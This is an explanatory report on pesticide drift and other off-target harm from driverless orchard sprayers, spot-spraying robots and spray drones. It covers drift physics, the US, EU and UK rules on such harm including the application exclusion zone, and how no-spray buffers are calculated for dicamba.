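# Off-target harm from autonomous farm machines and how regulators handle it

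## Driverless spraying machines and the harm they can do outside the field

Off-target harm is injury or damage that a farm machine does to people, crops, animals, land or water it was not meant to treat or touch. Spraying causes most of the concern because some of the pesticide can drift out of the field through the air even when the sprayer works correctly. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Introduction to Pesticide Drift* lists homes, schools, workers in adjacent fields, wildlife and streams among the things at risk. Drift can also make a neighbor's crop unsellable if the pesticide is not registered for that crop. State and local agencies in the United States receive thousands of drift complaints a year.

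Off-target harm from spraying and the law on it are both much older than driverless machines. In pesticide law, the label is the set of binding instructions, approved by a regulator along with the pesticide, for how, where and when anyone may use it. The applicator is the person legally responsible for an application, who often needs a license.

A driverless machine needs limits on off-target harm in a form it can act on. A side-effect constraint is an instruction to an autonomous system about what it must not disturb or damage while it carries out its task. If a sprayer's task is to kill the weeds in one block, a side-effect constraint might be to put no herbicide on the vines across the road. Together, the constraints have to cover everything within the machine's reach except the target of the task.

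### The machines in use by 2026

An airblast sprayer uses a fan to blow droplets into an orchard or vineyard canopy. The best-established driverless model is GUSS (Global Unmanned Spray System), a low, diesel-powered vehicle with a 600-gallon tank. A Californian spraying contractor developed it and first ran it in 2018. John Deere (2025), which now owns the manufacturer, reported more than 250 machines deployed and 2.6 million acres sprayed.

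A person still makes most of the choices that affect drift on this machine. According to the manufacturer, GUSS, someone maps the orchard, picks the nozzles, sets the travel speed, pump pressure and flow rate, and assigns each sprayer its rows. One operator then watches up to eight sprayers on a laptop in a pickup truck. The software steers, and the company's Select Spray system also detects each tree and adjusts the amount of spray to its size. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Fruits of Digital Labor* explains that steering was hard because the vehicle loses the signal from at least half its positioning satellites under the canopy, so a lidar (a laser range sensor) guides it there. The lidar also stops the vehicle when a person or object appears ahead. Neither account describes the software deciding whether the weather is fit for spraying.

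The R200, an orchard rover that XAG Australia launched in October 2026, is 80 centimeters wide and sprays while a single operator stands at a distance. Yamaha's Prospr orchard vehicle gained a herbicide attachment in June 2026. According to Martin (2026), in *Yamaha Agriculture Launches Herbicide Tool for Prospr Platform*, the attachment automatically opens the nozzles, mixes the tank, senses the fluid level and adjusts the application to the vehicle's speed.

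A retrofitted tractor is an ordinary tractor with an autonomy kit that plans a path, drives it and detects obstacles, while the farmer chooses the implement, the chemical and the rate. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes one such kit, which can plan and carry out a simple field task from a map. For orchards, Kubota and the software company Agtonomy are running a pilot on Kubota's M5L tractor that covers spraying as well as mowing (Martin, 2026, *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*). Different companies can supply the driving and spraying systems. In one pairing, Sabanto's system drives the tractor while Verdant's sprayer, behind it, picks out individual plants and weeds (Evertiq, 2026, *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation*).

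Spot sprayers use cameras to find weeds or plants and open only the nozzles above them, so software decides what receives the chemical. *Autonomous sprayer targets weeds around the clock* (Hoffmann, 2026) describes the Solix, a solar-powered robot with eight cameras on a 40-foot boom, at work in 13 US states and Puerto Rico. It stays in the field and treats weeds as they come up. The farmer sets limits for wind speed, temperature and humidity, and the robot pauses when its weather data fall outside them and resumes when they return within range. An executive of the manufacturer, Solinftec, put the herbicide saving at up to 85 percent. An earlier manufacturer's figure, in Bryson's slide deck *DPR’s Approach to Emerging Technologies*, was up to 95 percent. Either saving would be a real gain for neighbors, since there would be less herbicide to drift.

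Spray drones are uncrewed aircraft that apply pesticide or fertilizer. Typically, a person draws the field boundary and chooses the height, speed, droplet size and dose. The flight software then plans the passes, holds the height above the crop and adjusts the pump to match the drone's speed. Countries differ on whether spray drones may spray at all. In California, 83 people held apprentice or journeyman certificates for unmanned spraying in January 2025, up from 41 in October 2023. People with certificates for crewed aircraft may also fly spray drones.

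### How spray leaves the field

Spray drift is the movement of pesticide through the air, during or soon after application, to a place outside the target area. Droplet size matters most. Kruger, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Spray Drift of Pesticides*, reproduce these figures for droplets released 10 feet up in a 3 mph wind:

| Droplet diameter (microns) | Time to fall 10 feet | Sideways movement |
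|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 minutes | 1,100 feet |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 44 feet |
| 240 | 6 seconds | 28 feet |
| 400 | 2 seconds | 8.5 feet |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 4.7 feet |

Every nozzle produces a range of droplet sizes, so an operator can reduce the share of fine droplets but cannot eliminate it. Airblast sprayers add to that share whatever nozzle they use, because the fan's air breaks droplets into smaller ones on their way to the tree, as Sprayers101's *How Airblast Spray Droplets Behave (or Misbehave)* explains.

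Pressure also affects drift. Kruger and colleagues note that doubling the flow from a given nozzle takes four times the pressure, and that higher pressure makes finer droplets. If an automatic controller raises the pressure to keep the dose per acre steady as a vehicle speeds up, it will increase drift even though the dose is correct.

The higher a machine releases spray, the longer the wind can act on it. Droplets from a boom close to the crop arrive while they still have speed from the nozzle. The usual boom height for a common type of nozzle is about 20 inches. Airblast sprayers throw spray up through the canopy and drones release it from the air, so both give the wind more time to move the droplets.

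In the drift trials Tom Wolf describes in Sprayers101's *Fundamentals of Spray Drift*, stronger wind carried more spray off the field, but the amount landing downwind did not usually rise significantly, because turbulence lifted and diluted the cloud. The drift cloud was already 4 meters tall 5 meters downwind of the sprayed strip, and 30 meters tall at 100 meters. Only about a fifth of the drifting spray landed within roughly the first 100 meters. This protects the next field but spreads thinner contamination further away, which can come down later in rain or dust.

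Calm air can cause worse spray drift than a breeze. Kruger and colleagues report that most recommendations advise against spraying in wind below 3 mph or above 10 mph. The main reason for the lower limit is the temperature inversion. On a clear evening the ground loses heat and chills the air touching it, so the coldest, densest air sits at the bottom and stops mixing with the air above. Fine droplets then stay suspended in that layer and drift sideways, sometimes for miles.

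Temperature inversions usually start one to three hours before sunset and end one to two hours after sunrise, according to *Air Temperature Inversions* (Hofman and Thostenson, 2024). Winds of 4 to 5 mph do not break them up. At one North Dakota weather station in June 2018, inversions formed almost every day. The reliable test is to measure the air temperature at 6 to 12 inches above the ground or crop and again at 8 to 10 feet. If the upper reading is warmer, there is an inversion. A robot that works around the clock will operate during the hours when inversions usually occur, but wind speed, temperature and humidity measured at a single height cannot establish that one is present. A calm, clear night could satisfy limits on all three and still have an inversion.

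Hot, dry air also worsens drift by shrinking droplets in flight. Evaporation continues after the spray has landed, as pesticide turns to gas on leaves or soil and moves off, sometimes days later. EPA's *Pesticide Volatilization* treats this vapor drift separately from spray drift. The wind direction during spraying shows roughly where droplets will cause damage, but Wolf points out that the path of vapor depends on weather over the following days, including inversions that concentrate the gas near the ground again each night. Wolf advises avoiding volatile products. A sensor on the sprayer is little help because the machine may be on another farm when the vapor moves.

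### Collision, overshoot and the wrong plant

A driverless sprayer can also hit people. GUSS is 24 feet long and moves at two or three miles an hour. It has a touch-sensitive bumper as a backup to its lidar, and the operator can stop it remotely. The company also promotes a safety vest that cuts the drive when a crew member wearing it comes near, but this doesn't protect people without a vest, such as a child or a neighbor's picker.

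Driverless sprayers can also spray past the boundary. Inside Unmanned Systems describes a virtual fence on the orchard map that shuts the vehicle down if it crosses the line. It reports that an engineer at the company was content with positions accurate to within a foot, which seems reasonable for an orchard row. But the fence stops only the vehicle, and droplets can still drift across the line. The map also lasts for "the life of the orchard", but what stands next to the orchard may change in that time. A new house or a row of beehives does not appear on the map until somebody adds it.

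A spot sprayer's software can mistake a crop plant for a weed, even well inside the field boundary. A blanket sprayer does not have to tell the two apart, because the farmer has chosen a chemical that the crop tolerates. A robot that sprays a chemical the crop does not tolerate relies on its cameras to identify each plant correctly.

### What the driver did without being told

Bryson describes a 2014 case in Tulare County, California, in which four crews totaling 70 people were harvesting in an orchard while an airblast sprayer was operating in the next one, roughly 55 feet away. Some of the workers smelled a strong odor and developed symptoms. The applicator did not know the crews were there and stopped after learning of them. Twenty-eight workers fell ill and sought care.

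So the human driver is no gold standard. Bryson counts 110 episodes of illness involving airblast sprayers in California from 2010 to 2019, with 692 cases of exposure. Still, the spraying in Tulare stopped because there was somebody to tell. On ordinary days a competent driver also does a good deal of work that nobody writes down:

- Reading the air. Hofman and Thostenson list the signs of an inversion that a person picks up without instruments: dust hanging over a road, a strong smell that is not normally there, distant sounds that do not normally carry.
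- Noticing that the wind has turned, and knowing what now lies downwind. LSU AgCenter's *Pesticide Drift Management* describes a careful operator as one who tries to spray when the wind blows away from sensitive areas. Software needs a live wind direction for this, and an up-to-date map of the neighbors.
- Seeing people beyond the edge of the field. Cars parked along the next orchard mean pickers among the trees. A lidar that searches the row ahead for obstacles is looking in the wrong place.
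- Spotting a nozzle that streams instead of spraying, or a hose that has split.
- Remembering that the farm to the east is organic, or that the school bus stops at the corner at half past three.

A driverless sprayer needs a sensor, a map layer or a rule to replace each check a human driver makes, or a person close enough to keep making it. Regulators have already turned one of these checks into a rule by requiring an application exclusion zone, an area around the working sprayer that must stay free of people not involved in the application. The other checks are mostly habit and local knowledge, and a designer who has never driven a sprayer could easily leave some of them out.

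### Who regulates what

No single authority in the United States or the European Union regulates a driverless sprayer as a whole. Four bodies of law each cover part of it.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | The EPA registers products and approves labels; states enforce them and license most applicators | The European Commission approves active substances; member states authorize products and police their use |
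| Workplaces | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or a state equivalent covers general hazards; the EPA sets the rules on farmworkers' exposure to pesticides | EU directives set minimum duties for employers; national inspectorates enforce them |
| Machinery | No federal agency approves farm machines before sale; manufacturers rely on voluntary standards and face lawsuits | Manufacturers must show that a machine meets EU safety requirements before selling it |
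| Aviation | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes drone flights and agricultural aircraft operations | The EU sets common drone rules; national authorities grant most authorizations |

The rules in the American column are patchier than they look. Congress bars OSHA from spending money on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees. California has its own workplace regulator, which applies a long-standing rule about keeping an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment. The federal pesticide label provides much of the protection against drift, and EPA's *Improving Labels to Reduce Pesticide Drift* lists the factors on which the agency seeks more detailed instructions: droplet size, release height, minimum and maximum wind speed and, where necessary, buffer zones (strips where nobody may spray).

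The EU comes closer to regulating the sprayer itself. Since 2009, its machinery law has required pesticide equipment to be designed to limit drift, among other requirements. A regulation adopted in 2023 is due to replace the current Machinery Directive in January 2027.

In the United Kingdom, the Regulatory Horizons Council's *Unlocking the Potential of Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) in Agriculture* (2023) found that a spray drone needs an operational authorization from the aviation authority and a separate approval from the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates pesticides. A participant in one of the council's workshops complained that the approval process for pesticide spraying still centers on tractors with drivers.

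Writing from the regulator's side, Bryson explains that California's pesticide department has historically regulated pesticides and the people on and around application equipment, but not the equipment itself, with some exceptions. When AI decides how, where and what to apply, Bryson writes, "our jobs get a bit more complicated". The department can test a driver's knowledge of temperature inversions before issuing a license, and can penalize one who sprays toward a picking crew. If software opened the nozzle, the licensed person may have been in a pickup truck watching seven other machines, and the department has little experience examining the software.

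## Writing a rule against off-target harm

A rule against off-target harm can forbid the harmful result, require care, limit the conditions for spraying, or keep the sprayer a set distance from people. An orchard sprayer in California is subject to all four kinds of rule. They differ most in how much an applicator has to know to obey them, and knowing enough is harder when nobody is sitting on the machine.

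### Forbidding the result

The labels of most US farm pesticides forbid any application that gets pesticide on workers or anyone else, whether the spray hits them directly or drifts onto them, according to Feitshans's late-1990s survey, *An Analysis of State Pesticide Drift Laws*. The federal Worker Protection Standard, which governs farmworkers' exposure to pesticides, has contained the same duty since 1992. The duty applies at any distance and on anyone's land. Some states protect property in the same way. Feitshans quotes a Minnesota statute: "A person may not apply a pesticide resulting in damage to adjacent property."

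An outcome rule has the advantage of covering harms its drafter never thought of. But an applicator can't be sure of obeying it, because nobody knows where all the spray will go and who will be there. An inspector can check compliance only after spraying, from residue samples, damaged leaves and sick people.

A strict outcome rule also forbids a lot of harmless spraying. Labels often direct applicators to avoid drift, which implies that any drift is a violation. The *PUE Program Standards Compendium Volume 6*, the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's guidance for the county officials who enforce its rules, rejects that reading as unreasonable given how spraying works.

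Section 6614 of California's regulations moves the test to a point before the harm. The applicator must evaluate the equipment, the weather, the property to be treated and the surrounding properties, both before spraying and during it. No application may be "made or continued" when there is a "reasonable possibility" of any of these results:

- contamination of the bodies or clothing of people not involved in the application
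- damage to nontarget crops, animals or other property
- contamination of nontarget property that prevents its normal use

An applicator who sprays in hazardous circumstances has broken the rule even if nothing lands on anyone. Waving at people to leave doesn't allow the applicator to spray if they stay. The rule also covers vapor drift. In a 2010 case, *Jacobs Farm/Del Cabo v. Western Farm Service*, a California appeals court noted that the rule sets no time limit on when the damage might occur.

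California DPR advises counties that, with rare exceptions, damage or contamination is itself evidence that someone could reasonably have expected it. The applicator can still argue at a hearing that damage or contamination was not a reasonable possibility. In practice, then, section 6614 works as an outcome rule with a defense that depends on what the applicator should have known.

Section 6614 sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable possibility". The department decided against defined tolerances because it read the state's statutes and court decisions as requiring a negligence standard. A person can apply the phrase using judgment, but an engineer programming a sprayer to comply would have to choose, without guidance from the section, the probability of wetting a picker's sleeve above which the nozzles close. A threshold set too low would keep the machine from spraying on many harmless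 days, while one set too high would let it spray people.

### Requiring due care

The California legislature had already written a more lenient rule in 1978. *Section 12972* of the California Food and Agricultural Code (2011) requires people to use pesticides "in such a manner as to prevent substantial drift to nontarget areas."

The regulations define drift as substantial when more pesticide ends up outside the target area than would have if the applicator had used due care. A county therefore has to prove both that some pesticide left the target area and that the applicator was negligent. A small measurable residue can be substantial drift if carelessness put it there, and a much larger one is lawful under this section if a careful applicator would have caused it too.

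According to California DPR, the legislature tolerated some drift because some is expected whenever people spray from the air or from above the ground. A ban on all drift would have been close to a ban on spraying. The Alabama supreme court accepted a similar compromise in *Cooper v. Peturis* (1980), which Feitshans describes. It upheld a jury's verdict for the defendant even though unusual weather had carried pesticide off the site and the pesticide had done damage.

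A due-care rule errs by permitting harm that careful people cause. The neighbor in Alabama suffered the same damage as if the applicator had been reckless.

To comply with section 12972, an applicator needs to know what a "prudent and competent person" in the same business would do. Enforcing it takes a lot of work for one incident, because the county has to reconstruct the weather, the conditions around the target and every relevant decision the applicator made, then compare them with published good practice or the testimony of other applicators. California DPR recommends using the section only when the evidence of poor judgment is clear. If the applicator also broke a specific label instruction or permit condition, the county can charge that violation instead.

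Maine required applicators to minimize drift "to the maximum extent practicable". Residue in a sensitive area above 20 percent of the level in the target area counted as evidence that they had not done so, unless rebutted. So did any amount of residue that damaged crops or other vegetation in the sensitive area. Feitshans recorded these rules in the 1990s, and they may have changed since. The 20 percent test gives an inspector something to measure, but a fifth of the field rate of a toxic insecticide could be far too much in a school playground.

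Driverless machines make due care harder to judge, because it is judged by comparison with other people doing the same job, and there is little established practice yet for supervising eight sprayers from a truck. A county would also want to examine some decisions made months earlier, when an engineer chose the conditions under which the software keeps operating. Washington State changed very little at first. Hoheisel (2021), in *Autonomous Tractor Guidance*, reports that the state's handout for driverless tractors closely followed the rules for ordinary ones, including the duty to ensure no off-target drift. The state left room to add to the handout as it learned how the tractors respond to unplanned situations.

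### Limiting the conditions

A third kind of rule limits the causes of drift. Alaska's 1998 regulation, also in Feitshans's survey, forbids spraying in winds above the label's maximum or above "seven miles per hour, if no wind speed is stated in the labeling". The EPA seeks limits on droplet size and release height, as well as wind, on newer labels. It also lets a manufacturer print two sets of restrictions on one label, one for standard equipment and one for equipment with a verified drift-reduction technology, such as better nozzles.

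The applicator needs to know only the wind speed, pump pressure, boom height and nozzle type to obey these limits, and a sprayer can take all of these readings itself. Anyone with a wind meter can check the wind at the time, and an inspector can check it later if the machine keeps a log. Condition limits are also the easiest of the four to program, and the Solix weeding robot already pauses when the wind exceeds the farmer's setting.

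A wind-speed limit doesn't account for who is nearby. Alaska's default limit allows spraying in a 6 mph wind blowing straight at a harvest crew but prohibits it in an 8 mph wind blowing toward miles of empty scrub. A maximum wind speed with no minimum also permits spraying during a temperature inversion.

A limit on the wind during spraying also can't do much about vapor. In *Binder v. Perkins*, a Kansas case from 1973, the herbicide 2,4-D evaporated from a wheat field and destroyed a neighbor's alfalfa after the wind changed within 24 hours. The court held the applicator negligent because anyone in Kansas should expect the wind to change. A machine that checked only the wind at the nozzle would also have failed to account for that change.

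### Keeping a distance

Distance rules replace a judgment about danger with a measurement. Some protect fixed places. One set of county permit conditions bans aerial spraying of restricted pesticides within a quarter of a mile of a residential area or an "occupied labor camp", according to a copy from the University of California's agricultural extension service (UC ANR, 2019). California also bans some pesticides within a quarter of a mile of schools and daycare centers between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. on school days. When state officials adopted that rule, they cited 50 cases of pesticide-related illness on school campuses since 2005, according to Capitol Weekly.

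A machine can follow the school rule with a map, a clock and the school calendar. A rule about an "occupied" camp is harder to follow, because somebody has to find out whether people are living there that week. Fixed buffers often depend on how regulators calculate a distance for a particular chemical, which is a separate matter.

The application exclusion zone protects people wherever they happen to be. It moves with the sprayer and disappears when the spraying stops. EPA's *FAQs on the 2024 Application Exclusion Zone (AEZ) Rulemaking* (2024) explain how to work out its size, measuring horizontally in every direction from the outermost nozzles:

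- The zone is 100 feet for any application by air, by airblast or another air-propelled method, or as a fumigant, smoke, mist or fog. It is also 100 feet for any spray with droplets finer than "medium".
- The zone is 25 feet for other sprays released more than 12 inches above the soil or planting medium, with medium or coarser droplets.
- There is no zone for anything else, such as granules or a medium spray released at 12 inches or lower.

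"Medium" is one of eight droplet categories in an engineering standard, and nozzle makers print the categories in their selection guides. The category depends on both the nozzle and the pressure. If an automatic controller raises the pressure as a sprayer speeds up, the droplets may change from medium to fine, and the zone to keep clear will then grow from 25 feet to 100 feet in the middle of a pass. Around a single nozzle, the larger zone covers sixteen times the area. A robot that spot-sprays medium droplets from within 12 inches of the soil has no zone.

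On the farm, the employer must keep people out of the zone. The handler (the person applying the pesticide, who might not be licensed) must stop spraying at once if anyone is inside the zone, even on a neighbor's land or a public road, and may not resume until they have left. Trained and equipped handlers taking part in the application may stay. The farm's owner and immediate family, but not employees, may also stay inside a closed building if the owner has expressly told the handler that nobody else is in there.

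### Three versions of the federal zone

The EPA created the zone in 2015 because it had concluded that the ban on contact was not enough on its own. *Pesticides; Agricultural Worker Protection Standard; Reconsideration of the Application Exclusion Zone Amendments* (2024) explains that handlers already had to avoid spraying people but needed a guideline for how to do it.

In October 2020, after states and farm groups had complained that the 2015 rule was too complicated, the agency published a looser version. The agency said it wanted regulations that were "enforceable, clear, and effective" (EPA, 2020). A federal court in New York blocked the new version on December 28, the day before it was due to take effect, and it never came into force. The current version took effect on December 3, 2024.

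| | 2015 | 2020 (never in force) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine spray from a ground sprayer, released above 12 inches | 100 feet | 25 feet | 100 feet |
| Test for "fine" | Median droplet size below 294 microns | None needed | Below "medium" in the engineering standard |
| Person beyond the farm boundary | Handler must stop | No duty to stop | Handler must stop |
| Outsider on an easement, such as a utility worker with a right of access | Handler must stop | No duty to stop | Handler must stop |
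| Owner's family in a closed house | Must leave | May stay | May stay |
| Resuming while someone off the farm is still in the zone | Allowed by later guidance, if the handler judged that no contact would occur | No zone off the farm | Forbidden |

No later amendment had turned up by December 2026. The October 2024 rule is still the most recent entry on the zone in *EPA Finalized Rule to Reinstate Several Provisions* (2024), from the rule tracker run by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

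The farm boundary was the most important difference between the versions. Farm groups and state agriculture departments argued that a grower cannot control people on someone else's land and might have to leave strips beside busy roads unsprayed. The EPA answered that the handler only has to stop and wait, and the zone soon moves on. It conceded that this could be a burden on narrow fields beside heavy traffic.

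The agency's best evidence came from 17 incidents described in comments on the 2015 rule. It estimated that the zone could have prevented at least four of them and perhaps 12, depending on distances nobody had recorded. A zone that stopped at the farm boundary could have prevented one. These incidents are a poor sample for estimating how many injuries the zone prevents nationally, but they are enough to show that a zone ending at the property line would miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

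The last row of the table concerns whether handlers may use their own judgment. Guidance from 2016 and 2018 had let them stop, consider the wind and other conditions, and then resume with someone still in the zone beyond the farm. The US Department of Agriculture wanted to write that into the rule. A farmworker organization objected that this made safety depend on the handler's discretion, when the handler could instead check whether anyone was within 25 or 100 feet. The EPA came to agree, noting that a handler might think people in a passing car were safe. It cited a 2018 incident in California in which foam from an airblast sprayer came through the open window of a school bus and reached a student.

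A rule based only on distance can be too strict or too lenient. With a 100-foot zone, the handler must stop spraying for a person 90 feet upwind in a steady breeze, where the risk is small, but may continue with a crew 110 feet downwind unless another rule forbids it. Commenters cited studies that found airblast drift beyond 100 feet, and the EPA replied that the zone is a minimum and that labels can require more. Some soil fumigants have buffers of up to half a mile.

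The zone also ends too soon for some chemicals. Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against pesticides, describes a Kern County investigation of a case in which the insecticide chlorpyrifos drifted more than half a mile from an orchard and sickened workers in a cabbage field. The workers reported symptoms at least an hour and a half after the application.

Farm businesses had asked for distances that varied by product, or for rules based on wind and spray pressure instead. The EPA refused partly because many handlers lack the training to use such rules. That reason is weaker for a machine that could recalculate its zone every second. But an inspector or a picker in the next orchard could not check a zone that changed with every gust, though they can tell roughly whether a sprayer is within 100 feet.

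Even a fixed distance is hard to check afterward, because the zone leaves no mark on the ground. The EPA admits that much of its incident data doesn't include the distance to the sprayer. The rule also hasn't stopped people from spraying others at close range. In Washington State in 2018, spray from an airblast application 30 to 40 feet away reached a man driving to work. In Oregon in June 2023, a tractor spraying a neighboring field less than 25 feet away appears to have exposed 12 workers, of whom ten had health effects and one went to the hospital.

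### The Tulare case under each rule

In the 2014 Tulare County case that Bryson describes, an airblast sprayer was working about 55 feet from harvest crews of 70 people in the next orchard. The applicator did not know they were there, and 28 of them fell ill.

The federal ban on contact covers this case if drift reached the workers, as their symptoms suggest. But it could not have guided the applicator, who did not know anyone was there. Section 6614 offers more guidance because it requires an applicator to evaluate the surrounding properties. Not knowing about the workers would help the applicator only if that ignorance was reasonable, and a reasonable check should have found 70 people harvesting 55 feet away.

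Under the due-care rule, the county would have to prove that a careful applicator would have checked the neighboring orchard that day. It probably could, perhaps with other local applicators as witnesses. It would also need evidence of a measurable amount of pesticide, or harm from it, outside the target area. The smell would not be enough, because California DPR treats every odor as exposure to some chemical, but not as proof of substantial drift or a violation.

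Limits on wind speed, droplet size and spray height might have made no difference. Bryson does not give the wind speed, but an applicator could have complied with every limit on the label and still sprayed toward the crews.

The exclusion zone gives the clearest answer. The applicator would have had to stop, because an airblast sprayer has a 100-foot zone and the crews were 55 feet away. No such federal rule existed for orchards in 2014. Under the 2020 version, the duty to stop would have ended at the boundary if the two orchards belonged to different farms. California now has its own zone with the same distances. Under its wording, which Bryson quotes, no employer may "direct or allow" people not making the application to enter or remain in the zone. Read literally, that also puts a duty on the harvest crews' employer, who would have to know that someone was spraying next door.

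But a distance rule depends on knowing that people are there. The Department of Agriculture warned the EPA that handlers in orchards and vineyards "might not even see people passing" within the zone. The EPA replied that handlers must avoid contact whether or not a zone exists. That is legally correct, but it doesn't help a handler who can't see through the trees. A driverless sprayer has the same problem, and its sensors would have to detect people in someone else's orchard.

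In Tulare, a phone call to the neighbor would have supplied the missing information. The same thing happened in Washington State that April, when drift from two airblast sprayers in a pear orchard sickened all 20 people working in the cherry orchard next door. CDC, the US public health agency, suggested that farm managers could prevent such incidents by notifying their neighbors before they spray. The county permit conditions in UC ANR's slides already require something similar for restricted pesticides that need advance notice. The grower tells the county 48 hours ahead, and the county tells the adjacent growers.

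## Calculating a no-spray buffer

Regulators calculate the width of a buffer, or no-spray strip, in four steps:

1. Choose what to protect, and from what kind of harm.
2. Find the largest dose that does not cause that harm.
3. Divide that dose by the rate applied in the field. The answer is the tolerable fraction, meaning the share of the field rate that may land on the protected thing.
4. Read the distance off a deposition curve, which is a graph of how much spray lands at each distance downwind, as a share of the field rate. The buffer has to reach the point where the curve drops to the tolerable fraction.

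Most of this is laboratory work and arithmetic, but the first step is a choice, and it can change the answer enormously. Dicamba is a good example. It kills broadleaf weeds by mimicking a plant hormone, and farmers spray it "over the top" of soybeans and cotton engineered to tolerate it. Ordinary soybeans in the next field are extremely sensitive to it. Lowit and Peck (2022), in *Draft Ecological Risk Assessment for the Registration Review of Dicamba*, estimated for the EPA how far from the field spray drift could exceed the agency's level of concern:

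| What is at risk | Spraying from the ground | Spraying from the air |
|---|---|---|
| Bees, long-term exposure | up to 16 feet | up to 36 feet |
| Birds, short-term exposure | up to 24 feet | up to 67 feet |
| Land plants | more than 1,000 feet | more than 2,600 feet |

For people, the EPA saw no need for a buffer at all. It explained why in the decision memo for its February 2026 approval of over-the-top dicamba, which the American Soybean Association (2026) attached to a court petition. For one of the two forms of dicamba, the agency assumed that at most 26 percent of the field rate would land on neighboring ground. That is 0.13 pounds per acre, and people may already put 1 pound per acre on turf. (The application exclusion zone around the sprayer still applies.)

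The memo also gives three drift distances for plants. Drift could harm individual plants of ordinary species up to about 240 feet away, individual plants of endangered or threatened species up to about 310 feet away, and whole populations of those protected species only up to 15 feet away. The EPA set the buffer at 240 feet. Earlier labels also had a 310-foot buffer (Minnesota Department of Agriculture, 2023). Under the new label, an endangered plant 280 feet downwind could receive a harmful dose from lawful spraying. The EPA accepts this because its *Herbicide Strategy* (2024), the framework for such decisions, aims to prevent harm to populations.

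The size of a buffer also depends on the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The EPA set the threshold for ordinary plants at 10 percent visible injury, such as cupped leaves. It considers this cautious because plants usually show more injury than that by the time they have lost 5 percent of their height. That should be enough for a soybean farmer, who sells only the beans. It is less reassuring for a tree nursery, since the EPA acknowledges in the same memo that cosmetic injury can make an ornamental tree unsellable.

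### The AgDRIFT model

The EPA gets many of its deposition curves from AgDRIFT, a computer model that pesticide companies and government scientists developed in the 1990s. For ground and orchard sprayers, it offers only a basic version, Tier 1, which reproduces curves fitted to field trials. Someone assessing a ground sprayer picks a boom height and a broad droplet category but cannot enter the wind speed.

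For crewed aircraft, AgDRIFT calculates how droplets move through the disturbed air behind the plane. Tier 1 of this aerial model fixes almost every input, including the aircraft, its height and the wind. Tier 3 lets the assessor change these, along with the boom length, droplet sizes, number of passes, temperature and humidity.

Tier 1 works well as a screening test, because a product that looks safe under its pessimistic assumptions needs no further analysis. Tier 1 is a poor way to set the buffer for a product that fails the test, because the same assumptions make the buffer wider than it needs to be. The aerial spraying industry had long complained that Tier 1 was based on an outdated airplane and left out things pilots do to reduce drift. In April 2025 the EPA moved its assessments of crewed aircraft to Tier 3 to make them more realistic.

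A narrower buffer from Tier 3 is justified only if pilots fly under the conditions the assessor entered, so the label has to require the conditions that the narrower buffer depends on. AgDRIFT has no setting for spray drones, whose rotors move the air differently, so regulators have had to use drone trials instead.

### A worked example

The 2026 dicamba label allows 0.5 pounds per acre in one application. This example uses 0.000261 pounds (about a tenth of a gram) per acre as the harmless dose. In its earlier dicamba assessments, the EPA treated that amount as having no effect on soybean height.

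The tolerable fraction is 0.000261 ÷ 0.5 = 0.000522, or about 0.05 percent of the field rate, so the field rate is 1,916 times the harmless dose. The 2026 assessment has a similar figure, a risk quotient (the estimated exposure divided by the toxic dose) of 2,050 for individual endangered broadleaf plants. The EPA's figure also includes runoff, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the agency's view of dicamba's toxicity has not changed much.

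The next step needs a curve. Germany's reference curve for field sprayers is convenient because it is a simple formula. At a distance of *x* meters, the deposit as a percentage of the field rate is:

deposit = 2.77 × *x*^(−0.979)

| Distance downwind | Share of field rate |
|---|---|
| 1 meter (3 feet) | 2.77% |
| 5 meters (16 feet) | 0.57% |
| 10 meters (33 feet) | 0.29% |
| 20 meters (66 feet) | 0.15% |
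| 50 meters (164 feet) | 0.06% |
| 100 meters (328 feet) | 0.03% |

The deposit falls to 0.052 percent at 58 meters, so the buffer is about 190 feet. The curve is deliberately cautious, but about one in ten of the trial measurements still lie above it.

Buffers for very toxic products are so wide because the curve has a long, flat tail. The deposit falls by about 90 percent between 1 meter and 10 meters, but it takes roughly another 90 meters to fall by 90 percent again. Small differences in estimates of the tail therefore lead to large differences in buffer distance. Lowit and Peck's modeling for ground sprayers, which also covered higher rates and other crops, put the limit for plants beyond 1,000 feet.

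If the farmer fits nozzles whose coarser droplets halve the drift at every distance, the deposit falls to 0.052 percent at 28.5 meters, and the buffer shrinks from 190 feet to 94 feet. Halving the drift roughly halves the buffer because the deposit is almost inversely proportional to distance.

**With a narrower sprayed area.** The deposit at any point downwind is the sum of what drifts from every strip of the field. Suppose the farmer sprays only the 10 meters (33 feet) nearest the downwind edge. The unsprayed remainder would have acted like another field whose edge was 10 meters further away, so its share can be subtracted:

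deposit from the strip = deposit at *x* − deposit at (*x* + 10)

At 19 meters, a fully sprayed field would deposit 0.154 percent of the field rate. The part of the field beyond the first 10 meters accounts for 0.102 percent. Subtracting that leaves 0.052 percent, which is the tolerable fraction, so the buffer is now about 63 feet. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, because the subtraction treats the curve as if it came from an infinitely wide field, while trials spray fields of limited width.

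The buffer also depends on the shape of the area. A strip 33 feet wide and a quarter of a mile long covers one acre. By the same method, a square acre needs a buffer of about 118 feet, because more of its drift comes from ground further back.

### The February 2026 dicamba label

On February 6, 2026, the EPA approved three over-the-top dicamba products for two growing seasons, with the approval expiring on February 6, 2028. The label for one of them, Bayer's Stryax, requires the applicator to first check the adjacent land downwind. If sensitive plants such as grapes, tomatoes or ordinary soybeans are growing there, the applicator may not spray, whatever the distance. If the wind turns toward such plants during spraying, the applicator must stop.

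The applicator must then leave a 240-foot buffer between the last treated row and the downwind edge of the field. On a square 40-acre field, the buffer takes up 18 percent of the land, or a third if the wind blows diagonally and two edges are downwind. Adjacent roads, mowed strips, bare ground and some farm ponds can count toward the 240 feet, but only if nobody is on them, even inside a closed building.

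Farmers and the courts have seen the 240-foot figure before. EPA's *Memorandum Supporting Decision to Approve Registration for the Uses of Dicamba* (2020) raised the buffer to that width from 110 feet.

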